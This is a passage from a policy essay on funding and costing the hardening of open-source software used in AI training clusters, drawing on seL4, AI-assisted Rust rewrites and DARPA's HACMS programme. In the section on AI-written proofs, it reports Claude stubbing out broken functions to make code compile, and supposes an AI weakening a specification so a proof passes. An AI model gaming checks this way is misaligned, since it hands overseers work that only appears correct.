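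This is a counterexample to the strong form of Nevo's claim, since a leading company gave up time for security without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It is less certain how much it gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false announcement this public would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward. Amodei also used the essay to call for legislation that would bind every frontier company, which suggests he has limited faith in voluntary action.

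The delay is weaker evidence for shared software. Anthropic has a private reason to guard its weights, because it would lose a great deal if someone stole them, but hardening Slurm or OpenBMC would protect its competitors just as well. Recruits may well care whether a lab guards its models, but few are likely to choose an employer for its work on BMC firmware. Anthropic does not ignore shared code entirely, since one of its employees helped find the EDK II flaw, but finding a flaw costs far less than rebuilding the component so that such flaws cannot occur.

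Rivalry can make an operator either less or more willing to pay. Consider the operator that would gain $35 million from work costing $30 million. If each of its six rivals' gains cost it even $1 million in lost advantage, it would no longer fund the work alone. On the other hand, a state that steals one American lab's weights becomes a stronger competitor to all of them, and Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. An operator might therefore value its rivals' security out of self-interest. In the original example, an operator that valued each rival's $8 million benefit half as much as its own would count $32 million in benefits and pay the whole bill. It isn't obvious whether the companies' fear of each other or their fear of a common enemy is stronger.

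### What open source is worth, and what companies spend on it

Arguments for funding open source often start from its enormous value. In the best-known estimate, from 2024, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou valued widely used open-source software in two ways. Rewriting all of it once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses it had to write its own, the total cost would be $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. According to The Decoder, the researchers combined a census of the open-source code inside companies' products with data on the code that runs on companies' websites. Wladawsky-Berger gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the larger figure, depending on the assumptions.

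That larger figure is unrealistic, since many companies would buy a product or do without instead of writing their own copy. Both figures also rest on counting lines of code. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) objects that this leaves out maintenance and non-technical work, and that good data on usage do not exist. *Measuring the Invisible* (2026) adds that most such models make simplifying assumptions about a project's structure and history. Line counts are especially unsuitable for valuing hardening, because deleting code can make a program safer but lowers its measured value.

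Whether hardening is underfunded depends on how much loss the next million dollars would prevent. Neither of Hoffmann's figures measures that, and even a perfect estimate of total value would not show underfunding. Water, for example, is worth more than almost anything, but a given town should not necessarily spend more on its pipes.

Estimates of spending on open-source software are less certain than they look. *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, 2024) estimates that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year worldwide, based on a 2024 survey by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and university researchers. Only 159 of the 501 responses had enough information to use, and those organisations contributed $1.7 billion a year. The researchers valued staff time at $45 an hour and assumed that about 21,000 organisations contribute worldwide, with the same spread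 of large and small contributors as in public records of code changes on GitHub. Other plausible assumptions gave totals from $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion.

One respondent accounted for $622 million of the $1.45 billion of labour in the sample, so a single misjudged answer could change the result a lot. The method of counting matters even more. The hours that organisations reported directly, in 47 responses, added up to only $9 million. Most of the larger total comes from multiplying the number of employees who work on open source by the share of time they spend on it, and respondents gave only broad answers for both. Boysel and colleagues also cite a study that put US investment alone at $37.8 billion in 2019, a higher figure because it covered 7.6 million public code repositories.

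The make-up of the spending is probably more reliable than the total. Carter and Woodward (2024), in *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024*, report that 86% of the spending is labour and 14% is cash. Of the cash they could break down, 57% goes to contractors and 4% to individual maintainers. When Boysel and colleagues asked what kinds of code contribution organisations make, bug reports and new features each made up 19% of the answers, and security audits 6%. These are shares of answers, not money, but they fit the pattern in training software, where companies supply plenty of engineers, whose managers decide what they work on.

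### Four principles for dividing the bill

Suppose some hardening is worth doing and nobody is doing it. Who ought to pay?

An obvious answer is that those who benefit should pay. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that when people cooperate under rules that restrict them all, those who have obeyed the rules have a right to the same obedience from others who benefited. John Rawls limited the duty to people who had voluntarily accepted the benefits of a just arrangement. An operator that chose to run Linux on 50,000 machines has surely accepted some benefit, and its rivals might fairly expect it to help maintain the software.

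Robert Nozick replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that nobody has to pay for books that a stranger throws into their house with a bill attached. This is a serious objection to charging for high assurance. A company that was content with ordinary Slurm did not ask anyone to verify it, and the licence let the company use it for free. Some philosophers answer that people can owe a share of the cost even of benefits they cannot avoid, such as clean air. But that argument is weaker when the group disagrees about which goods to produce, and operators disagree about how much security they need.

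A different principle is that whoever creates the risk should pay, as polluters pay for clean-up. AI developers create risk by producing weights that are worth stealing and could be dangerous if misused. Liability law can apply this principle after harm happens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should answer for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault, but that liability needs regulation alongside it. Mowshowitz agrees, because a company's incentives under liability do not match what safety requires.

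Liability is hard to assign because several parties can contribute to a breach. A state might steal a model by exploiting a bug that a programmer at one company wrote, a server maker shipped, and an operator left unpatched for a month. The state will not pay, and a court would struggle to divide the blame among the others. Some thefts will never be discovered. Damages also go to the victims rather than the maintainers, so a developer that fears a lawsuit may harden its private copy without improving the upstream project.

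Or the richest could pay. The $30 million in the example is far more than the small firms that work on coreboot for servers could afford, while NVIDIA or Google could afford it easily. But a large oil company could also afford to verify a scheduler, and it is hard to see why it should. The principle is therefore useful mainly for choosing among those who already have some other reason to pay. Even then, having the richest pay tends to give control of shared software to the companies that already have the most power over it.

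The last candidate is the taxpayer. The argument is that protecting AI systems from hostile states is a matter of national security, and defence is the textbook example of a public good that governments fund through taxes. Nevo argues that if AI is critical to national security, the US should start treating it that way. He wants the government to pay now for tools that would allow a rapid move to SL5 later, even if companies don't deploy all of them immediately. Public money can also fund work that private funders neglect. Gates and colleagues note that companies support the projects they consider critical to their own business, which leaves gaps in foundational code that many organisations share.

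The strongest objection to public funding is that taxpayers would be subsidising some of the richest firms in the world. How serious this is depends on what the firms would have done without the money. If one operator stood to gain $35 million from the work and would have paid for it anyway, a $30 million grant buys no extra security and leaves that operator $30 million richer. The grant does pay for something nobody else would have bought if the operators would have gained $21 million between them and the public $40 million. Officials can rarely tell which case they are facing, and a company that expects a grant has good reason to claim it would not pay for the work itself. Open code also can't be kept within one country, so American taxpayers would be paying to harden Chinese clusters as well.

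Each principle is weakened by the objection to it, but the principles agree more than one might expect. When the work mainly protects a company's own models or products, benefit, risk and wealth are all reasons for the large AI developers and their suppliers to pay, and there is little case for public money. The case for public money is stronger near the top of RAND's scale, where the work is meant to stop the most capable states and much of the benefit goes to people who own no AI chips. Even there, taxpayers could reasonably ask the companies to pay for the part they would gain from themselves.

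### Five tests for a payer

Someone with a duty to pay may still be bad at getting software hardened. Five tests help judge whether a payer could do it.

| Test | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Can it provide enough money for the whole job? | It pays for an audit but not for fixing what the auditors find |
| Duration | Will it pay for years of upkeep? | Funding ends, and the proof covers only an old version |
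| Competence | Can it judge what to fund and whether the result is sound? | It accepts a proof whose specification leaves out a likely attack |
| Neutrality | Can rivals use the results on equal terms? | The hardened code works best on the payer's own chips |
| Reach | Can it get operators and suppliers to adopt the result? | The upstream code is safer, but server makers keep shipping the old code |

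The duration of funding is easy to underrate. One respondent to Boysel and colleagues' survey complained that funders "like to pay for new features but not closing issues and basic maintenance". Formal verification makes the problem worse, because the proofs must be maintained along with the code. A payer that offers $10 million once may therefore do less good than one that offers $2 million a year for a decade, even if both could cover the initial work.

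To be competent, the payer, or someone it trusts, must be able to choose the component where extra assurance would stop the most serious attacks, and to recognise a weak result even when it comes with an impressive report. Employing clever engineers does not guarantee either ability.

Neutrality often conflicts with the motive to pay. In Olson's privileged group, the large member pays because it gains more than anyone else, and it can most easily gain more by steering the work towards its own products. A payer with no stake in the market avoids that temptation but may know less about the software. Some companies in the funding survey forbid their staff to contribute to projects that competitors maintain, so a payer that rivals suspect of bias can lose their staff's contributions even when it behaves well.

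How widely hardening reaches clusters depends on who controls the copies they run. For firmware, that includes server makers as well as operators. Default settings also matter. Ray's login check was optional, so an operator who installed the new version but kept the default settings was no better protected against anyone who could reach the cluster.

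## How much would hardening cost?

Published prices for making code safer range from about $0.15 to $1,000 per line. The lowest figure covers only the AI bill for translating a program, while the highest covers years of skilled work. AI has made new code very cheap to write. Most of the remaining cost is the time people spend deciding what the code should do, checking that it does it, persuading operators to switch, and maintaining it for years.

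### What it cost to prove seL4 correct

The best evidence on what high assurance cost before AI comes from seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the machine. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues presented a proof that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, met its specification, assuming that the compiler, assembly code and hardware worked correctly.

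Five years later, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reported that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. Of the latter, about 9 went on general tools and libraries, 11 on the proofs and half a person-year on the formal specifications. The whole effort cost $362 a line. Because the tools now existed, the team expected a second kernel of the same kind to take 8 person-years, or $127 a line. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives similar figures of 25 person-years for the original and fewer than 10 for a repeat.

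This was cheap by the standards of high-security software. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying secure products, and an industry rule of thumb puts the cost of its second-highest level at $1,000 a line. At that price seL4 would have cost about $8.7 million, with weaker evidence that it was secure. seL4 also cost only two to three times as much as Pistachio, an unverified kernel from a similar university setting, according to the seL4 team's blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016).

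Student projects and an early port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but Klein and colleagues report that they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

A training cluster would need more than the $362 covers. Proofs that the kernel keeps programs from altering or reading each other's data cost another $78 a line, and checking the compiled program took about two more person-years. The proofs still do not rule out leaks through timing. They also effectively assume that devices cannot read and write memory directly. AI chips and network cards do this constantly, so applying the seL4 result to a training host would take more work.

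### Keeping a proof up to date

The cost of repairing a proof after a change to the code depends less on how many lines change than on how many other parts of the proof relied on them. Klein and colleagues describe several cases:

| Change to seL4 | Work to make the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local speed-up | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New, self-contained system call | 1 day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
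| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| New kind of single-use permission | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last row is the most worrying for a scheduler. The change was small, but it broke assumptions about permissions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took 17% of the original proof effort. Slurm has a major release about every six months. If each release contained one change this disruptive to a verified part, the repairs would take as much effort as the original proof about every three years. The verified part's owners could avoid most of these repairs by keeping it small and changing it rarely, though that would limit which features they could add.

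Verification saves some maintenance. Once the proof is complete, and as long as its assumptions hold, programmers no longer have to fix coding errors in the verified code.

### Prices per line

In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Dan Wallach, who started DARPA's TRACTOR programme, cites a much higher industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines of old software by hand. Two AI-assisted rewrites from 2026 and a proposal called the Great Refactor are at the low end of the range.

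| Work | Division | Price per line |
|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate for rewriting old code | $1 trillion ÷ 1 billion lines | $1,000 |
| seL4, first time | About $3.1 million ÷ 8,700 lines | $362 |
| seL4, if repeated | About $1.1 million ÷ 8,700 lines | $127 |
| Great Refactor, proposed | $100 million ÷ 100 million lines | $1 |
| Bun, AI bill only | $165,000 ÷ 535,496 lines | $0.31 |
| GitHub Copilot runtime, AI bill only | $120,000 ÷ 800,000 lines | $0.15 |

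The costs in this table are not directly comparable, so they do not show that AI has cut the cost of secure code several thousandfold. The seL4 price includes a proof, while the two rewrites rely on tests and review. The last two rows leave out the engineers' pay. The Bun figure is also based on lines of the old program, and the GitHub figure on lines of the new one.

The $1,000 estimate also looks high for code that its owners understand well. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, thinks rewriting it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. At $280,000 each, including benefits and taxes, that is $840,000, or about $1.57 a line. Anthropic puts the old price of a million-line migration at $3 million to $4 million, or $3 to $4 a line. Wallach doesn't break down the $1,000, but old code often lacks good tests, and the people who wrote it may have left. Both would make a rewrite much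 more expensive.

Wallach told IT Brew in 2024 that converting 99% of the code automatically would hypothetically cut costs by a factor of 100 (*DARPA wants automation to cut costs of rewriting legacy C code*). That would reduce $1,000 a line to $10, but only if checking the automatic part is free and the last 1% is no harder than the rest. Neither is likely, because code that is hard to translate automatically tends to do something strange with memory.

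### The Bun and GitHub rewrites

Anthropic bought Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript, in December 2025. Most of Bun was written in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves the programmer to manage memory. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer and up to 64 copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated it into Rust in 11 days.

Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448. It then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests. For each change, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it. These reviewers saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

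The tests mattered most. Bun's test suite is in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged against the Rust version, and it makes more than a million separate checks on most platforms. Sumner merged the new code only after the whole suite passed. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed, but it also fixed 128 bugs from the old version. About 4% of the Rust code sits in "unsafe" blocks, mainly because Bun calls large C and C++ libraries. Work continued after the 11 days, with 11 rounds of AI security review and continuous testing of every parser, so the full cost is higher than the AI bill. That bill was still about a fifth of the estimated cost of doing the job by hand, and Sumner says the team would never have stopped other work for a year to do it that way.

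GitHub's rewrite of the runtime behind Copilot, its AI coding assistant, is weaker evidence of the price of security. The runtime moved from TypeScript, which already provides memory safety, to Rust, so the main gain was speed. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and that coding agents wrote most of the code. Stephen Toub led the work, while teammates reviewed the code and built the connections to other software. One engineer's pay for that time would add about $78,000, raising the price from $0.15 to $0.25 a line before counting the teammates' pay.

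The team replaced the runtime piece by piece while continuing to ship releases. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, or batches of changes submitted for review, averaging more than 6,000 lines each. Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. That may be acceptable for a coding assistant, but for the part of a scheduler that decides who may run what, the operator would have to rely on the tests and the AI reviewers.

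Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub as writing that the project would once have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two". Both rewrites come from companies that sell AI coding tools and have a reason to publicise successes, but they are still strong evidence about speed. A Microsoft job advertisement had set a goal of one engineer translating a million lines in a month, and *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* called it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers could modernise a multi-million-line codebase in months. Bun is smaller than such a codebase, but Sumner went faster than the advertised pace.

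### What a rewrite can lose

In *Think twice before translating all C to Rust*, AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso objects that a rewrite loses the lessons held in old code. A strange-looking check may be there because a machine once failed in an unusual way, and nobody may have written down why. This worry dates back to at least 2000, when the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the "single worst strategic mistake" a software company can make (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026).

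Bun's translation from Zig to Rust, for example, introduced a regression in how it stored long file names. The old code stored them in blocks of 2,048, but the translation used a placeholder of 64. This cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects ran into the limit. It also exposed an old counting error that could have made the Zig version write outside its memory. In the Rust version, the error crashed the program instead. A crash is much less harmful than an attacker taking control, but in a scheduler it could still interrupt a training run.

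A rewrite loses less when it follows the original closely. Sumner chose an almost line-by-line translation, which kept the old structure, so the team could still find its way around the code. But the translation also kept some old mistakes and uses more unsafe blocks than a fresh design would. A rewrite that also improved the structure could produce cleaner code, but the people writing it would need to understand why the old structure existed.

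Good tests preserve many of the lessons learned from the old code, which is partly why the Bun port worked. A scheduler is harder to test fully because some of its faults appear only when thousands of machines are running and a few fail at a bad time. For Slurm, it would be sensible to run the old and new versions side by side on real workloads for months. This would require little AI use but a lot of engineers' attention.

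### The Great Refactor's budget

*The Great Refactor*, published by Bradley and Sastry in August 2025, proposes a five-year non-profit organisation that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust. Under the proposal, the US government would provide $50 million to $75 million and industry would provide 30–40% of the total. Companies that contribute would get early access to the results, which could make rivals that don't contribute wary of the project.

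| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 43 staff, including benefits and taxes | $69.9 million |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | $10 million |
| Rent, legal work, travel and other overheads | $8.25 million |
| AI use | $5 million |
| Outside attack tests and rewards for finding bugs | $5 million |
| Total | $98.15 million |

One weak point in the budget is its AI allowance of $0.05 a line, which is well below what the 2026 rewrites cost. AI use for 100 million lines would cost $15 million at GitHub's rate and about $31 million at Bun's. Cheaper models might close the gap, and even Bun's rate would raise the total only to about $124 million.

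Human review is a bigger problem. The plan includes 15 Rust engineers to check the translations. Over five years, each would have to check about 1.3 million lines a year, or more than 5,000 every working day, which is too many to read carefully. Bradley and Sastry expect review time to be the main bottleneck, and they want automatic tools to compare the old and new code, with experts as a last check. Wallach thinks producing evidence that the two programs are equivalent is harder than translating the code, because an old project's code is often its only specification.

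The proposal's claimed benefit is a saving of about $2 billion. Bradley and Sastry assume that 70% of vulnerabilities come from memory errors, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that an exploited one costs $4.8 million on average, and that fixing any vulnerability costs $3,000. Each memory error therefore costs an expected $27,000:

0.5% × $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000

To save $2 billion, the rewrite would have to remove about 74,000 memory errors. If those are 70% of all vulnerabilities, the code must contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities, or roughly one for every thousand lines. Bradley and Sastry do not state this rate, although the saving depends on it. With one vulnerability per 10,000 lines, the saving would be about $200 million, still twice the cost. With one per 25,000 lines, it would be about $80 million and the project would lose money.

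The calculation also assumes that every user switches to the new code and that it introduces no new vulnerabilities. But an average of $4.8 million may be too low for software that everyone shares. Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate of at least $500 million for Heartbleed, a single 2014 memory error in OpenSSL. None of these figures measures the harm from a state stealing or sabotaging a frontier model.

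The Great Refactor might not reach that software anyway, because it would favour widely used projects with few maintainers and good tests. Slurm and OpenBMC have large corporate backers and would have to compete with small libraries that have unpaid maintainers. Most of the common container runtimes don't need translating.

### Could AI write the proofs?

AI may eventually cut the cost of proofs more than the cost of rewrites. A proof checker automatically rejects a faulty proof, so nobody has to trust or even read what the AI wrote. There is no equivalent automatic check for a translated program, so its buyers must decide how much testing is enough.

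In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues tested AI models on more than 12,000 formal specifications. Models wrote the code and a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44% in a verifiable form of Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. Models have improved a lot since, so these rates are probably out of date. But most of the tasks were far smaller than an operating-system component, where one proof may depend on facts about the whole program.

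The seL4 figures give a rough limit on how much AI could save. If AI had produced all the proofs and proof tools for free, people would still have spent 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel and 0.5 on the specifications, which together make up 12% of the original 22.7. The cost would have fallen from $362 to about $43 a line. AI could also reduce the programming time, so the cost could fall below $43.

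The saving could also be smaller, because people learned from doing the proofs. The first stage of the proof led to about 500 changes in the specifications, and Klein and colleagues attribute about half to errors in the algorithms or design. If an AI meets the same difficulties, somebody has to decide whether to change the program or the specification. An AI told to finish the proof might choose whichever is easier. When told to make the code compile during the Bun port, Claude replaced broken functions with empty ones until Sumner changed the instructions. In verification, an AI could similarly weaken the specification until the proof was easy, and the proof checker would accept the result.

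Writing the specification for a scheduler means agreeing on what the program should allow. For example, someone must decide whether an administrator may read another team's job, and what happens to a user's permissions when a machine loses contact partway through a task. AI can list these cases, but the operators have to decide them, and they may want different answers.

Adoption takes years even when the code is ready. *Four Years of Momentum* (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026) recounts that Prossimo, a project for memory-safe internet software, was mainly building its tools in 2023. Its version of sudo, the program that gives Linux users administrator powers, became the default in Ubuntu in late 2025. That is a success, but sudo is much easier to replace than the scheduler of a working cluster.

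### A rough budget for three components

Suppose a payer wants to harden one container runtime, one scheduler and one BMC firmware, and maintain them for five years. Assume the runtime has 100,000 lines of Go, the scheduler has 500,000 lines of C, and the BMC firmware has 400,000 lines of C++, excluding the Linux kernel beneath it. These are round assumptions, and real projects could easily be half or twice as large. Go is already memory-safe, so only the other 900,000 lines need translation.

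The low budget pays for an AI translation, a fairly quick human review, one outside audit of each component and two engineers per component for upkeep and adoption. The high budget pays for slower review, yearly audits and five engineers per component. It also pays for a verified core of 10,000 lines in each component, covering the decisions that matter most for security.

The pay estimates are based on the Great Refactor's figures, which work out to $280,000 a year for a Rust engineer and $308,000 for a verification expert, including benefits and taxes. At $308,000 a year, the original seL4 effort would cost about $800 a line today. The high budget uses this figure instead of the lower cost of repeating such an effort, because a scheduler's decisions involve many machines at once and are probably harder to verify than a small kernel.

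| Item | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI translation of 900,000 lines | $0.3 million, at Bun's rate | $0.9 million, at $1 a line |
| Human review of 1 million lines | $1.3 million, at 1,000 lines a day | $6.4 million, at 200 lines a day |
| Outside audits | $1 million | $5 million |
| Verified cores, 30,000 lines in total | None | $24 million |
| Repairing the proofs for five years | None | $20 million |
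| Engineers for upkeep and adoption | $8.4 million | $21 million |
| Total | $11 million | About $77 million |

The estimate for proof repairs assumes one change a year as disruptive as seL4's new permissions. The price of each audit, about $330,000, is also an assumption. If AI cut the cost of proofs and their repair to 12% of the old level, the high budget would fall to about $39 million, and engineers and reviewers would account for about 70% of it. AI translation is a tiny part of either budget, so even a tenfold error in its price would not change either total much.

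Neither budget would make a cluster secure against the most capable states. Both leave out the training framework, the Linux kernel on the training hosts, and the closed firmware on the AI chips. Even the high budget would pay to verify only 3% of the code in the three components it covers.

Both budgets are small compared with the cost of a large training cluster. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs about $5 billion if each chip, with its share of the servers, network and building, costs $50,000. The low budget is 0.2% of that, and the high budget is 1.5%. If seven operators each had one such cluster and split the high budget equally, each would pay $11 million, or about 0.2% of its cluster's cost.

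Even if operators got the hardened code for free, they would bear costs outside the code budget. If hardening slowed a $5 billion cluster by 1%, it would waste $50 million worth of hardware, more than four times the low budget. The slowdown could be smaller or even zero, since training jobs spend most of their time on the AI chips and Bun became 2–5% faster after its move to Rust. Downtime is harder to avoid because operators have to take machines out of service to install new BMC firmware. They can do this in batches or during planned maintenance, but the cluster costs about $2.7 million a day when its price is spread over five years.

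## Can defence research programmes such as HACMS pay?

DARPA has already spent more on high assurance than the $77 million in the high budget. Between 2012 and 2017 it spent about $106 million on High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme to protect the software of drones, helicopters and other vehicles. DARPA hired professional attackers to test two aircraft, and they could not break into the rebuilt software. But DARPA funds research for a fixed term, after which somebody else has to maintain the software and persuade people to use it.

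### How a DARPA programme works

Most public research funders wait for researchers to propose projects. DARPA usually starts with a programme manager, an expert it employs for a few years to pursue an idea. Wallach, for example, suggested in December 2022 that DARPA replace the C programming language. DARPA announced the resulting programme, TRACTOR, in July 2024, and work began in June 2025, two and a half years after his suggestion.

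Teams of companies and universities compete for the contracts. According to DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), the slides from a briefing for bidders, reviewers judged each proposal on its own merits, and DARPA could fund all, some or none of them. DARPA offered no grants. Its contracts set deliverables and deadlines, and Wallach warns that DARPA may drop teams that perform poorly.

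DARPA split HACMS into three phases of 18 months each. Every phase ended with tests, for which the researchers had to supply vehicles that worked. In the last phase, they also worked with "transition partners", the military programmes that might adopt their tools.

Two of the HACMS bidding rules matter for anyone who wants to copy the programme for training clusters. Foreign teams could take part where security and export laws allowed, so Data61, the Australian research organisation where seL4's developers worked, was able to join. DARPA asked only for the right to use the software for government purposes, which does not make the software open source. The aircraft team published its tools and models anyway, but a programme for clusters would need to require an open licence from the start.

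### What HACMS built

DARPA put $8.3 million into HACMS in fiscal year 2012 and $16.1 million in 2013. The budget peaked at about $24 million in both 2014 and 2015. In early 2015 DARPA asked for $34.5 million for 2016, but the programme got $20.5 million that year and $13 million in 2017, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017). The figures for 2015 and 2017 are estimates from partway through the year, so the total of $106 million is approximate.

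HACMS funded work on a quadcopter, a helicopter, an unmanned ground vehicle and an American-built car. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2014) records that the first tests found significant vulnerabilities in all four. The aircraft are the best documented. *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017) lists the team as Rockwell Collins, Boeing, Galois, Data61, HRL and the University of Minnesota. The team developed its methods on the quadcopter, which everyone on the programme could examine. Boeing's engineers then applied them to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

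The engineers began with a formal model of which programs each aircraft's software contained and which of them could communicate. The team rewrote the quadcopter's flight control in Ivory, a restricted language designed by Galois that compiles to memory-safe C. On each aircraft's mission computer, which communicated with the ground, seL4 kept the programs isolated from one another. Another tool used the model to generate the code that connected the programs, so that the finished aircraft would match the design the team had analysed.

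According to *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website, the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods". That phrase covers very different levels of assurance. seL4 came with a full proof of correctness, while the main guarantee for most of the Ivory code was memory safety, much as it would be for Rust. The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system with no proof. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues explain that the team accepted this because the mission computer shielded the flight computer from the outside world.

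### What the attackers could and could not do

DARPA assumed an attacker who knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. The hired attackers, called the Red Team, had six weeks for each round of testing. In the first round, they stopped the quadcopter from accepting its operator's commands in mid-flight, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They broke into the unmodified helicopter in less than an hour because of configuration and memory problems in other companies' software.

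| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work, both aircraft | Source code and documents | They took control of both |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | Source code and documents | They could not break in remotely |
| Phase 2, both aircraft | The same, then administrator control of the Linux system beside the critical software | They could not get out of that system or disturb the flight |
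| Phase 3, helicopter | Malware on a USB device and in the camera software | They could not disable the camera or change the route |

The second phase is the most relevant to training clusters, where defenders must assume that an attacker may already control one job. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes an attack that the Red Team launched from inside the quadcopter's Linux system during a flight. The attack destroyed the unprotected camera software, but the quadcopter flew on normally. The Red Team wrote in its final report that the aircraft resisted most attacks "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". In the last phase, the team found no memory corruption or isolation failures in the verified components it examined.

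Most of this evidence comes from insiders. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards all managed the programme, and Launchbury also founded Galois, one of the contractors, according to Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*. DARPA's case study also makes one test sound more dangerous than it probably was. It says the agency trusted the software enough to risk two pilots' lives while the Red Team attacked the helicopter in flight, but Cofer and colleagues note that a safety pilot could switch off the autonomous controls during flight tests. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that DARPA later invited everyone at the DEF CON hacker convention to attack the quadcopter, and nobody succeeded.

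The tests also left out attacks that a state would certainly try on a training cluster. The researchers assumed that the hardware was correct. They treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, so attackers with stolen credentials were out of scope. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) similarly points out that a correctly formed message can still do harm if the protocol permits it. In a cluster, an intruder could use a researcher's account to run a job that copies the weights, even if the scheduler were perfectly verified. An intelligence service could also spend much longer than six weeks on an attack. HACMS is therefore strong evidence that high assurance can remove exploitable coding errors, but much weaker evidence on whether a cluster could reach SL5.

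### What happened after the money ended

The quadcopter's secure autopilot, SMACCMPilot, is open source and withstood every attack the Red Team tried, but *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* notes that it has not been widely adopted. This may be partly because it had only about 80% of the original autopilot's GPS waypoint navigation at the end of the first phase, and because its developers wrote it in a language that few drone programmers knew.

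The hand-over to the military went somewhat better. During the last phase, researchers studied how to use the tools in ground robots, driverless military trucks, ship control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, and some included a working demonstration. DARPA says it has since applied the tools successfully to satellites and convoy trucks, but it does not say how many are in routine use.

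seL4 has done best, but DARPA did not create it. Australian public money paid for most of the original research, and Fisher and colleagues write that the existence of seL4 and of CompCert, a verified compiler from France, was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS at all. DARPA paid to extend a proven component and show what it could do.

In April 2020 seL4's developers and some of its users set up the seL4 Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, to look after the project and collect membership fees. In May 2021 Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, stopped supporting the research group behind seL4. This budget decision put the team at risk while the US military was adapting the kernel for its own vehicles. The University of New South Wales took the group in, and several of the people who had written the proofs started a company, Proofcraft, to maintain and extend them.

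Since then, much of the work on the proofs has depended on customers with specific needs. HENSOLDT Cyber, a German security company, paid for a proof on RISC-V processors, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre paid for one on 64-bit Arm processors. The Chinese car maker NIO has built part of its cars' operating system on seL4. Because anyone can use the code, American defence money has also helped a Chinese company.

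### PROVERS, TRACTOR and the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA followed HACMS with Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), for which it requested $17 million in fiscal year 2018. The plans for CASE included "provably secure, maintainable" open-source software for running networks. PROVERS, which began in 2024, develops proof tools for engineers who do not specialise in formal verification. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, leads one of the PROVERS teams, which includes Proofcraft and the University of New South Wales. Defence money has therefore returned to seL4, but through a new research contract rather than a commitment to maintain it.

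PROVERS could be more useful for maintaining proofs than for writing them. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. If OpenBMC adopted a verified component, its ordinary maintainers would have to repair the proof whenever they changed the code, or pay one of those experts to do it.

TRACTOR has six teams, whose methods range from machine learning to programming-language theory. Wallach's early results came from small C programs written for testing, and he thought it too soon to say which team was ahead. AI companies have not waited for TRACTOR, as the Bun rewrite shows, and Wallach asks whether DARPA still needs the programme. He answers that developers will want evidence that the new code behaves the same way before they abandon the old code. If TRACTOR's teams learn how to produce that evidence cheaply, the programme will still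 be useful.

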